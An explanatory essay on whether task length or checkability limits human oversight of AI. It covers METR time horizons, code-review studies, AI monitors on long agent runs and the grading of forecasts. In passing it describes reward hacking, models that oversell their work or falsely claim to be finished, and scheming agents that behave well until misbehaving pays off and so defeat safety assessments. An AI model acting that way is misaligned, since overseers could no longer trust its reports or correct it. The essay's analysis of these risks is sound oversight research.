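# Short tasks that cannot be checked and long tasks that can: does length or ground truth set the limit of human oversight?

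## What do "long" and "checkable" mean when applied to a task?

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to find out whether an AI system has done what they wanted. They read its answers, test its code, and approve or reject its plans. AI systems now take on jobs that would occupy a skilled person for hours or days. People who think about supervising these systems often assume that humans will become unable to check AI work at some point as tasks get longer, because short tasks are easy to check and long ones are not. This view, which we call the *horizon divide*, holds that task length is the main thing separating work humans can check from work they cannot.

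Some outputs, such as a forecast or a choice between research proposals, take minutes to produce, but nobody can grade them. Other work, such as a mathematical proof written in a form that a computer can verify, would take a person weeks or longer, but a machine can grade it easily. Both kinds of case count against the idea that length sets the limit of human oversight. Whether they are exceptions or signs that something else sets the limit depends partly on what "long" and "checkable" mean, and people use both words in several senses.

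### Task length

The length of a task usually means the time a human expert needs to finish it. This definition comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page kept by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the figure.

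*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. At the upper end, an engineer needs eight hours to rewrite a trading simulator for graphics chips to make it run up to thirty times faster.

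METR gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so it should succeed on about half the tasks of this kind that take a skilled human that long.

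The curve is logistic. For a task of length t and an agent with horizon h, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever β is. With β at 1, GPT-5 would have an 80% chance on a task of 34 minutes and a 20% chance on one of about nine hours. This roughly matches how real agents behave, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

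An average success rate of one half can hide large differences between tasks. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can easily check the outputs soon learns which kind of task they have, but without a check they can't tell which outputs are wrong, and about half of them are. Writing for METR (2026), a main contributor to the horizon paper warns against delegating every task shorter than the horizon for this kind of reason, because some tasks that are hard to verify, and where errors matter a lot, are only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more. The horizon measures success, not whether anyone else could tell a success from a failure.

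A task's length also depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own code fixes to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'. A "two-hour task" in METR's sense therefore takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, but may take someone who knows the project a few minutes.

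METR's measure of task length barely reflects how rare the required skill is. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same time for people who can do them, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein, a METR researcher, replied that METR wants to factor out expertise and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires. A task that is short by METR's measure can therefore still need a rare specialist to do it, and perhaps another to judge it.

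### Steps, running time and size of output

Much confusion about "long-horizon" AI comes from measuring how long the agent runs instead of how long the task is. METR's figure refers to the length of the task, not the time an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than humans do.

Counting an agent's steps has a different problem, because incompetence inflates the count. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that was told to ask a colleague where some code was stored, copy it and start a server. The agent sent the question to the wrong person and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions over 22 minutes, which the task did not require. The paper notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations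 into one of eighty.

Counting only the steps a perfect agent would need gives a measure of length that depends on the task and not on how well a given agent performs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this count the intrinsic horizon in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, and put it at eight for finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200. But eight clicks and eight days of laboratory work could have the same intrinsic horizon, so it cannot replace human time as a measure of how much work a supervisor would have to follow.

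The size of the output is a poor guide to a task's length too. One of the harder tasks that Rein describes asks for a collision in a modified hash function, meaning two different inputs that produce the same value. Finding one takes a good knowledge of the published attacks and a fair amount of time, but the answer is just two strings, which can be checked immediately by running the function on both. Conversely, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A truly long task has parts that depend on each other, as when each fix to a complex system exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

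### Ground truth and checkability

*Ground truth* is a fact or procedure, independent of the judge's opinion, that settles whether an output is right. A task is *checkable* if an available person or procedure can reliably tell good outputs from bad ones with acceptable effort and expense. The two are distinct, though they often occur together. Ground truth can exist where no checker has access to it, and people can sometimes judge well without being able to state the rule they are using. Four questions help identify the problem in a given case.

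1. Does a settling fact exist? For a sum, it does. For the claim that one short story is better than another, there may be nothing beyond the opinions of readers.

2. Can the checker get it? Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, points out that the problem and the proposed solution together fix whether the solution is correct, and yet a checker may have no idea how to work that out without privileged information such as an answer key. With the key, grading a competition maths answer takes a glance. Without it, grading is almost as hard as solving the problem.

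3. When can the checker get it? The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a general population. The gap between giving an output and learning the fact that settles it is the *resolution delay*.

4. Does the check capture what was wanted? Every check runs against a *specification*, a statement of what the work is supposed to achieve, and specifications leave things out. An AI system can exploit the gap by satisfying the check without doing what the check was meant to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR looks for this in its own results, with human reviewers going over suspicious runs before it finalises the scores.

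If the answer to any of the first three questions is "no", a supervisor may have nothing to check the work against, at least for now. A "no" to the fourth is worse, because the work passes the supervisor's check and the supervisor wrongly concludes that it is good.

Wei also offers a list of what makes verification easy. He has five conditions:

- objective truth, in that everyone agrees what a good solution is
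- speed, so that checking one solution takes a few seconds
- scalability, so that many solutions can go through the check at the same time
- low noise, meaning that the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely
- continuous reward, meaning that the check can rank solutions and not only pass or fail them

He wrote the list with training in mind. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the ones that score well are reinforced, so a slow check that handles one attempt at a time is almost useless. Such a check can still work for oversight. For example, a hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI system's treatment protocol could use a check that took a month and returned only a yes or no, as long as the answer was right. Objective truth and low noise matter in both settings, but speed, scale and ranking matter much more for training.

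None of the five conditions is about how long the work took. In Wei's examples, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, while fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A site like Instagram took a team of engineers years to build, yet he says any layperson can quickly verify that it works. That is a little too generous, because a layperson can see that photographs load but not whether the site leaks passwords, which is the fourth question again.

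His more useful observation is that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Someone who writes an answer key, or a set of test cases that covers a programming problem well, makes slow grading fast for everyone who comes later. Somebody still has to solve the maths problem once, or think hard about how a program might fail, so preparation helps mainly when there are many outputs to grade. It also may not cover every answer. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, but a grader would still need to look up an obscure name. Checkability therefore depends on who is checking and what they have prepared, as well as on the task, and it can change while the task's length stays the same.

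### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Tasks can also be *crisp* or *fuzzy*, depending on how clear the standard of success is. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, takes these terms from a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. The terms mark the ends of a spectrum, and most real work lies between them.

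Bowkis and colleagues separate the question of whether a task is crisp or fuzzy from the question of whether people can check it. Saying whether a picture contains a bus is a fuzzy task, because nobody can write down precisely what makes the answer correct, but almost anyone can judge it at a glance. They treat writing similarly, as a fuzzy task on which people can give a model reliable feedback.

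The cases that worry them are *hard-to-supervise* fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. If judges made independent, random mistakes, a supervisor could ask more of them and take the majority view. When judges share a mistake, asking more of them only makes the supervisor more confident in it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and polling more physicists would not have helped. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and special relativity in 1905. The episode is also a reason not to read Wei's first condition too literally, since universal agreement about what is right is weaker than ground truth.

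A task can have a crisp standard of success that a supervisor can't apply in time. A forecast that a named candidate will win next year's election is easy to check after the election, but not for a supervisor who has to decide today whether to act on it.

### Two properties, four combinations

Length and checkability can be set against each other, with one example for each combination.

| | Checkable on delivery | Not checkable on delivery |
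|---|---|---|
| **Short** (minutes to hours) | Writing a single function that comes with unit tests, which are small automatic tests of one piece of code | Choosing between two research proposals |
| **Long** (weeks to years) | Reimplementing a whole program, with the original there to compare against | Setting a ten-year research strategy |

The function and the strategy make the horizon divide look obvious. The strategy is hard to grade even after ten years, because nobody sees what a different strategy would have produced. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among their hard-to-supervise tasks. Choosing between proposals takes only minutes, but it is hard to grade for the same reason. Researchers already test AI systems on whole programs and other long coding tasks, as in MirrorCode, a benchmark discussed in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*.

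Length and checkability are separate properties by definition. The examples in the left-hand column belong there only as long as their checks are available. Without the unit tests, someone has to read the function and reason about it, and a reviewer without the original program has weeks of new code and nothing to compare it to. Removing the check doesn't change how long either task takes a skilled human. Length can also vary while the method of checking stays the same. Comparison with an original can be used to check a program of a hundred lines or a hundred thousand, though the larger one will need more test inputs.

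That does not refute the horizon divide, because two properties can be separate by definition and still be correlated. Age and income, for example, tend to rise together over much of a working life. If nearly all real work resembled either the function or the strategy, length would be an excellent rule of thumb for checkability, and tasks in the other two cells would be rare. How length and checkability are correlated in practice is an empirical question that a table with one example per cell cannot answer.

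The question cannot be answered from METR's data either, although they are the best measurements of task length available. Software scores every task in the original suite. Rein gives this as one reason for the focus on programming, since it is really hard to write code that can tell whether a piece of fiction is good. The suite has since grown to about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). A suite assembled this way contains short and fairly long checkable tasks, but almost none from the right-hand column. To learn whether longer work is harder to check, one would have to study work that was not chosen for being checkable.

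## Why think that length decides what humans can check?

Discussions of AI safety often present the horizon divide as a problem of work too big for anyone to read. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. They argue that humans could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user intended, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. This would also affect training, because developers steer today's models mainly by rewarding behaviour that human raters score highly, and raters who can't tell good code from bad will reward some of the bad.

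The code in the example is not only long but also complicated, and its author is more capable than its readers. A reviewer might fail to understand a hundred lines by a far better programmer, but would find a million lines of simple, repetitive code more tedious than confusing. Burns and colleagues isolate the gap in ability by training a strong model on labels from a much weaker one. They use chess puzzles, 22 sets of language-classification questions and a set of judgements about chatbot replies, none of which involves long work. The supervising models make mistakes because they are weak, so the results are not evidence that length alone makes supervision fail.

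Earlier that year, Leike, one of the paper's authors, had described the problem in terms of difficulty. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) argued that AI progress keeps enabling AI to do harder tasks, but does not enable humans to reliably evaluate harder ones. His example was again an entire code base, which is hard to evaluate because it may contain many subtle bugs.

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) measures progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by task length. It defines a *t-AGI* as a system that outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time t for the task. Ngo expects long tasks to be hard for AI because staying coherent over time is difficult, long episodes take a model further from what it saw in training, and longer attempts mean developers gather data more slowly. These reasons explain why AI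 might fail at long tasks, but not why people might be unable to check them. His one-hour level includes diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions, which can be very hard to check, while his one-month level includes writing an operating system, which people can at least run. Still, because his scale runs from a second to a year, it is natural to look for the point on it where people can no longer supervise AI.

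By 2026 agents were running long enough to make this a practical worry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that monitoring single actions is no longer enough for models that work on their own for hours, days or weeks, because every step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also says that the volume and complexity of an agent's activity can exceed what users can follow and evaluate. Both concern how much an agent does, which differs from the time a skilled human would need for the task, though the two tend to grow together.

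### How length could make work harder to check

The simplest reason is that longer work takes longer to read. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines of code an hour (an illustrative rate, not a measured one), a change of 16,000 lines takes 40 hours, a full working week. The million lines in Burns and colleagues' example would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time reading.

Reading time could also limit the length of tasks a human can check. If reading a piece of work takes a fraction r of the time a skilled human would need to do it, a supervisor with B hours to spare can read work with a task length of up to B/r. With r at one fifth and B at eight hours, the limit is 40 hours. Length alone would decide what the supervisor could read if r were about the same for every task, but if r varies a lot, the supervisor may have time to read one job and not another of the same length.

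The effort of reading can also grow faster than length, because a reviewer has to think about how the parts affect each other. Ten files form 45 pairs, and 100 files form 4,950. Good programmers design software so that most pairs don't affect each other, so a review takes far less effort than checking every pair would, but a reviewer who doesn't know the design has to find out which pairs matter.

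Longer tasks are also more likely to contain an unnoticed error. If each step has a probability p of an error that both the agent and the reviewer miss, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one such error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, this is about 1% for ten steps, 10% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000 steps. A second reviewer who catches nine in ten of the remaining errors reduces p to 0.01%, which lowers the probability over 1,000 steps to about 10%, but over 10,000 steps it is again about 63%. More careful review therefore lets people reliably check longer tasks, but it doesn't remove the limit on length.

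The formula is pessimistic because some early errors come to light later, as when a program crashes because of a mistake made a hundred steps before, and many errors do no harm. It is also easy to confuse with a similar calculation about success rates. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that a system with a 50% time horizon of one hour would have a 99% horizon of less than a minute, if METR's logistic curve holds that far out. That calculation measures how often the system fails, not whether a supervisor will notice. An agent that often fails in obvious ways is easier to supervise than one that seldom fails but hides its failures well.

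Redoing a long task and comparing the results is an unreliable way to check it, because the second attempt often fails. Epoch AI points out that METR's human testers succeeded at nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour ones. The way METR paid them encouraged them to guess quickly and give up early, so the drop overstates how much harder the longer tasks were.

A third problem is that later work hides early choices. Sun and colleagues mention an agent that drops incomplete records from a data set. If the data come from a health survey, people who skip questions may be sicker than people who answer them all, in which case the agent's later results would describe a healthier group than the one the user asked about. A reviewer who starts from the final report would see a correctly calculated average for the wrong people, and nothing in the report would direct them to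 the line near the start of the run where the mistake was made. Long runs add a further risk, since OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions as the runs went on.

Finally, a pass or fail verdict on the finished work gives little information about which step went wrong. The verdict carries at most one bit, while identifying one faulty step among 1,000 takes about ten bits, because 2^10 is 1,024. A supervisor who can test the state of the work at any point therefore needs about ten tests, each halving the stretch where the fault could lie. Without intermediate tests, they have to read through the steps. Epoch AI names this difficulty, which researchers call *credit assignment*, as one of the obstacles to splitting big jobs into short ones. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to repair the work or train the agent to do better, but someone who only has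 to accept or reject the result needs only a correct verdict.

### What happens when people review larger changes

Programmers check each other's work before it goes into a shared code base, which provides direct evidence on how size affects human review. Most of this evidence is consistent with the horizon divide. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two earlier studies. Dos Santos and Nunes (2017) found that larger changes worsened every outcome they used to measure review effectiveness, and Baum and colleagues (2019) found that reviewers did better on smaller changes. Bosu and colleagues (2015), cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that the share of review comments that were useful fell as a change touched more files.

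*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) quotes developers who complain that large changes are difficult to review and take a long time to read, and it notes that the Linux project's guidance suggests a ceiling of 100 lines. Yet in a study of the Eclipse and Mozilla projects that the paper cites, reviewers gave excessive size as the reason for only 0.3% of rejections.

The largest recent study, *Does Order Matter?* (2026), covers 330,000 pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) from 182 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It finds that each additional file in a pull request lowers the odds that any given file receives a comment by about 8.7%. If that effect is constant, ten additional files lower the odds by about 60% (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Files later in the list also contain more bugs that reviewers missed. We would expect this if reviewers tire or start to skim, although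 later files may also differ in kind from earlier ones.

Comment counts should be treated with caution as a measure of checking, because the same study found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. The drop in comments therefore shows that reviewers give less attention to each part of a large change, but it does not show how many more bugs get through. The relationship between the size of a pull request and its hidden bugs was also nonlinear.

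Review also depends on more than size. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites research in which modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. It also reports that most of the defects reviewers find concern how easy the code is to understand and change, not what it does. So reading even a short change is a weak test of whether the program works. All these studies count lines or files, which are only a rough guide to how long the work took.

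### AI monitors on long agent runs

Sun and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, is closer to the situation that worries people because it deals with the supervision of AI agents. The supervisors are also AI models, which the researchers call monitors. A monitor reviews code or the record of an agent's work and picks out the decisions a user should verify. The researchers tested eight models on three sets of 100 software cases.

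- In *SpecGAP*, the researchers delete a few requirements, usually four or five, from the document that describes a program. The monitor has to find the behaviour in the code that the document no longer covers.
- In *SilentSwap*, they make five changes to a working program. Each change contradicts the document, but the program still passes all its existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
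- In *FeedbackTrace*, the monitor reads the record of a real session between a user and a coding agent, up to the moment before the user objected to something. It has to name the decision at issue and point to the evidence for it.

The researchers divided each set into thirds by input length, measured in *tokens* (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), and averaged the scores of three of the models. On FeedbackTrace, the monitors pointed to a correct piece of evidence in about 67% of sessions in the shortest third, where the median input was 9,500 tokens, and 42% in the longest, where it was 86,000. On SilentSwap, the score for locating the altered code, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.557 in the shortest third to 0.429 in the longest, while the median input grew from about 12,700 to 31,900 tokens. Scores on SpecGAP also fell, but by less.

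In SilentSwap and FeedbackTrace, the number of things to find is fixed at five changes or one decision, so a longer input mainly means more material to search. This fits the argument about how much reading a check takes. But the thirds contain different cases, and the longer ones may be harder for other reasons. The monitors also missed the evidence in a third of the shortest sessions, so a good part of the difficulty was not due to length. How well people would do on the same material is unknown.

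Part of the loss on longer inputs may be avoidable. Sun and colleagues wrote a program that groups and links related pieces of evidence before the monitor reads them. The program raised the SilentSwap score on the longest third to about 0.544, almost as high as the monitors scored on the shortest third without it. It also helped on the shorter inputs. So the amount of work an agent has done does not determine how much a supervisor has to search through.

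### The assumption that checking means reading

The calculations above assume that a supervisor checks work by reading it, or at least by following how the agent produced it. The 40 hours for 16,000 lines is reading time. The 63% chance of an unnoticed error is the chance that readers miss something, and it does not measure what a test of the finished product would reveal. An *outcome check* is a test of the finished product that does not require reading how it was produced. If a good one exists, the effort it takes need not depend on how many steps the agent took.

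In the talk where he described the unreadable code base, Leike also said that we can tell who played better in a game of chess by looking at who won, without understanding the winner's strategy. Even where people do have to read, he pointed out, they may not have to read everything. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but if an AI assistant names the faulty line and an input that triggers the fault, a programmer can confirm it fairly easily. This reduces the work only for the bugs the assistant reports. A supervisor still has no assurance about bugs that the assistant misses or, if it is untrustworthy, hides.

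Someone who believes in the horizon divide can reply that outcome checks cover only what somebody thought to test. SilentSwap supports this reply, since all 500 of its altered behaviours contradict the written requirements but pass the existing tests. Burns and colleagues' question of whether the million lines are safe to run is harder still, because harmful code could behave perfectly until some condition that the tests never produce. The supervisor has to read the work to check whatever the tests leave out, and longer work takes longer to read. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often supervisors can check what matters without reading the work.

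### Three versions of the claim

"Long work is harder to check" can mean at least three things, and different evidence counts against each.

| Version | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | All sufficiently long work is uncheckable (length is sufficient), or only long work is (length is necessary) | One very long task that people can check, or one short task that they can't |
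| Average | Longer tasks are more often uncheckable than shorter ones | A representative sample of tasks in which they are not |
| Causal | Making a task longer makes it harder to check, other things equal | Comparisons in which only the length changes and checking gets no harder |

A forecast that nobody can grade and a huge proof that a computer can verify would refute the universal version of the horizon divide, but not the average or causal versions. Similarly, some lifelong smokers never get lung cancer, and some people who have never smoked do. These cases show that smoking is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disease, but they are consistent with smoking causing it and with smokers getting it more often than other people.

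The average version is the easiest to believe from experience. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. The author saw this mostly on tasks that were larger or more difficult, fell outside ordinary software engineering, or could not easily be checked by a program. The account rests mainly on one person's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which the author says was untypical. It also can't separate the effect of length from that of lacking a check, because the two occurred together. However, when the models skipped parts of a long job, they tended to skip the trickier parts, where it was not immediately apparent whether the work had been done, and this points towards the lack of a check.

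Either the average version or the causal version can also be true without the other. Teams that build large programs usually write automatic tests for them, partly because nobody could check the whole program by reading it. Long projects might therefore have better checks than short ones on average, even though length itself makes checking harder. But projects that last for years often have vaguer goals than an afternoon's work, and a vague goal makes work hard to judge whatever its length. Longer tasks could then be less checkable on average without length being the cause.

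Even if both versions are true, they don't establish the horizon divide, the claim that length is the *main* thing separating checkable from uncheckable work. Length could double the effort of checking while the presence or absence of a good outcome check changed it a thousandfold. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers would have to keep the work and the method of checking the same and vary only the amount. For example, they could plant the same five changes in a full program and in a cut-down version, then ask human reviewers to find them. The code-review studies and Sun and colleagues' comparison of thirds both compare different pieces of work, so they support the average version better than the causal one.

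## Why can a one-line forecast be impossible to check when it is given?

An analyst forecasts a 70% chance that a government will fall before June. A supervisor can read this in two seconds, and there is no long record in which a mistake could be hidden. But the supervisor cannot tell when the forecast is given whether 70% is a good estimate or a careless one, so short work can be uncheckable too. Waiting until June helps only to a limited extent, because whether the government falls won't show whether 70% was the right number.

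### Grading a probability

If an analyst gives a government a 70% chance of falling, the forecast looks good if it falls, but if it survives, the analyst can point out that things with a 30% chance happen often. A single event can only refute a forecast of 0% or 100%. To grade anything in between, people score many forecasts whose outcomes they know.

The usual score for a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − z)², where p is the stated probability and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the true chance that the government falls is 70% and a second analyst said 90%.

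| Forecast | Score if the government falls | Score if it survives | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The second analyst is overconfident, but gets the better score whenever the government falls, which is 70% of the time. The first analyst scores better only on average, over many such questions. If the true chance is π and the forecast is q, the average score is π(1 − π) + (q − π)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is zero only when q equals π. A rule that gives the best average score only to the true probability is called *strictly proper*. Counting how often a forecaster favoured the right side is not strictly proper, since 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

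Rare events need far more cases. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a serious accident at a certain kind of factory at 1% a year, and the true rate is 2%. In 50 factory-years there would be no accident at all 36% of the time at the true rate, and 61% of the time at the stated one, so a clean record says little. A one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the error needs about

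[(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / 0.01]² ≈ 800

resolved cases. At that size the analyst's figure implies 8 accidents and the true rate implies 16. The Brier score barely registers the mistake, adding only (0.01)², or 0.0001, to the average. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, punishes errors near zero more heavily, but it can't make accidents happen sooner.

The calculation also assumes the cases are independent. A hundred questions that all depend on the same election carry much less information than a hundred unrelated ones.

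### Late answers and missing answers

Many forecasts can't be checked when they are given but can be checked later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* includes the question of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Everyone will know the answer by the end of that year. Until then, a supervisor can look at how well the forecaster has done on questions that resolved sooner.

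Forecasters' track records may not settle whom to believe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some of them subject experts and some *superforecasters* (people with outstanding forecasting records), about long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Its later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, graded them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. That tie gives no reason to prefer either group where they disagree about the longer term.

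Other forecasts never resolve. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens first, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. If the Democrats lose, there is no outcome to check the forecast against. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets, where people bet on events, have to refund the bets in that case. The problem is worst for someone choosing between policies. A minister who asks for crime forecasts under five different police budgets will adopt one budget, and nobody will ever score the other four.

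A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence here too. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters.

Even a conditional forecast that does resolve may not answer the question the minister cares about. People usually want to know what a policy would *cause*, and the condition may just be a sign of something else. Alexander's example is that voters might elect Democrats because the economy is already bad. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that:

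- the economy is bad before half of all elections
- Democrats win 80% of the elections held in a bad economy and 40% of the rest
- a bad economy stays bad 70% of the time and a good one turns bad 20% of the time, whoever wins.

The economy will then be bad after 53% of Democratic wins and about 33% of Republican ones, although the winner does not affect it. A voter who thought the winner caused this difference would be badly misled, even if the forecaster got both figures exactly right.

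Forecasters can reduce this problem by working through the combinations of other relevant facts, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI. Alexander knows of no study of how well this works. It is hard to test because history runs only once, so the institute's researchers are turning to *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This lets them check causal forecasts against ground truth, at least inside the game. The results will be informative about real forecasts only if the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting is similar in both settings.

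### The chance that the next agent is scheming

Some forecasts can be checked only after an event that nobody can safely wait for. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research on making the next generation of agents safe. Each round ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. By scheming they mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

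The assessment gives a single number, and presumably there is a fact that settles it, since the agent either has a hidden objective or doesn't. The direct test would be to put the agent in a position to do serious harm and see what it did. But the harm that would prove the forecast wrong is the harm the forecast is meant to prevent. Good behaviour wouldn't prove the forecast right either, because a scheming agent has good reason to behave well until it can gain by misbehaving.

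Researchers can't solve this by collecting more cases, because each generation supplies only one new agent, and telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk would take about 800 comparable agents, with the truth known about each. They therefore rely on indirect evidence from honesty tests, warning signs in a model's internal activity, and experiments on models they have deliberately given a flaw. Someone then has to judge how much can be inferred about the new agent from this evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.

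Combining the results is hard even if each one is sound. Suppose ten papers each find no scheming, and each has a 20% chance of missing it when it is there. If the papers fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if they all rest on the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes all ten miss it, the chance is at least 5%. A reader who overlooked the shared theory would underestimate this chance by a factor of about half a million, even if the data in every paper were correct.

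In most fields, later work exposes errors of this kind, but here a mistake could lead developers to deploy a dangerous agent before anyone noticed. This is less worrying if a scheming agent would first give itself away in small things. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. They doubt this will hold for agents more capable than people.

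### Consistency checks

A supervisor can test forecasts for contradictions before they resolve by asking for several at once. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such contradictions in areas where nobody could grade a model's answers individually. For instance, a sports record can only improve over time, but GPT-4's forecasts of future records sometimes got worse from one year to a later one.

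In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) test forecasters against ten consistency rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add to 100%, and the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both. They measure a violation as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose an AI gives each of the two main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency. A trader could sell, for 60 cents each, one bet per party that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

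Contradictions were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, broke the rule about opposites in 58% of cases on questions from forecasting sites, even allowing for small errors. The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had since resolved. Models that broke the rule about A and B more also tended to forecast worse. Violations of that rule had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Violations of the rule about opposites were a much poorer predictor of accuracy, with correlations of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

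Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. To test whether consistency itself improves forecasts, the researchers wrapped GPT-4o mini in a program that adjusted its answers to reduce contradictions between them. The answers became more consistent on the rules the program used, but neither consistency on other rules nor accuracy reliably improved.

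This makes sense because consistency only describes how forecasts relate to each other. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one about opposites. "10% yes, 90% no" is as coherent as "90% yes, 10% no", though at least one of them is badly wrong. A failed check therefore proves that at least one number needs to change, but not which one, and passing doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. These can identify inconsistent forecasters now, but nobody can measure the forecasters' accuracy on those questions until they resolve.

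### Testing forecasters on the past

Researchers can build a forecaster's record faster by asking about events that have already happened. In a *back-test*, they give an AI system only the information available at some past date, ask it to predict what happens next, and score the answers immediately. The method works only if the system doesn't already know the answers.

Keeping the outcomes of past events from language models is difficult because the huge collections of text they learn from may report those events. Telling a model to ignore information about later events doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably separate information by date. Testers can choose events from after the model's stated training cutoff, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that these cutoff dates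 are unreliable.

Search engines leak information about the future in subtler ways. In a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, although the date had no special link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. One result carried the wrong date. Another was probably an old page that ranked highly only because of what happened later.

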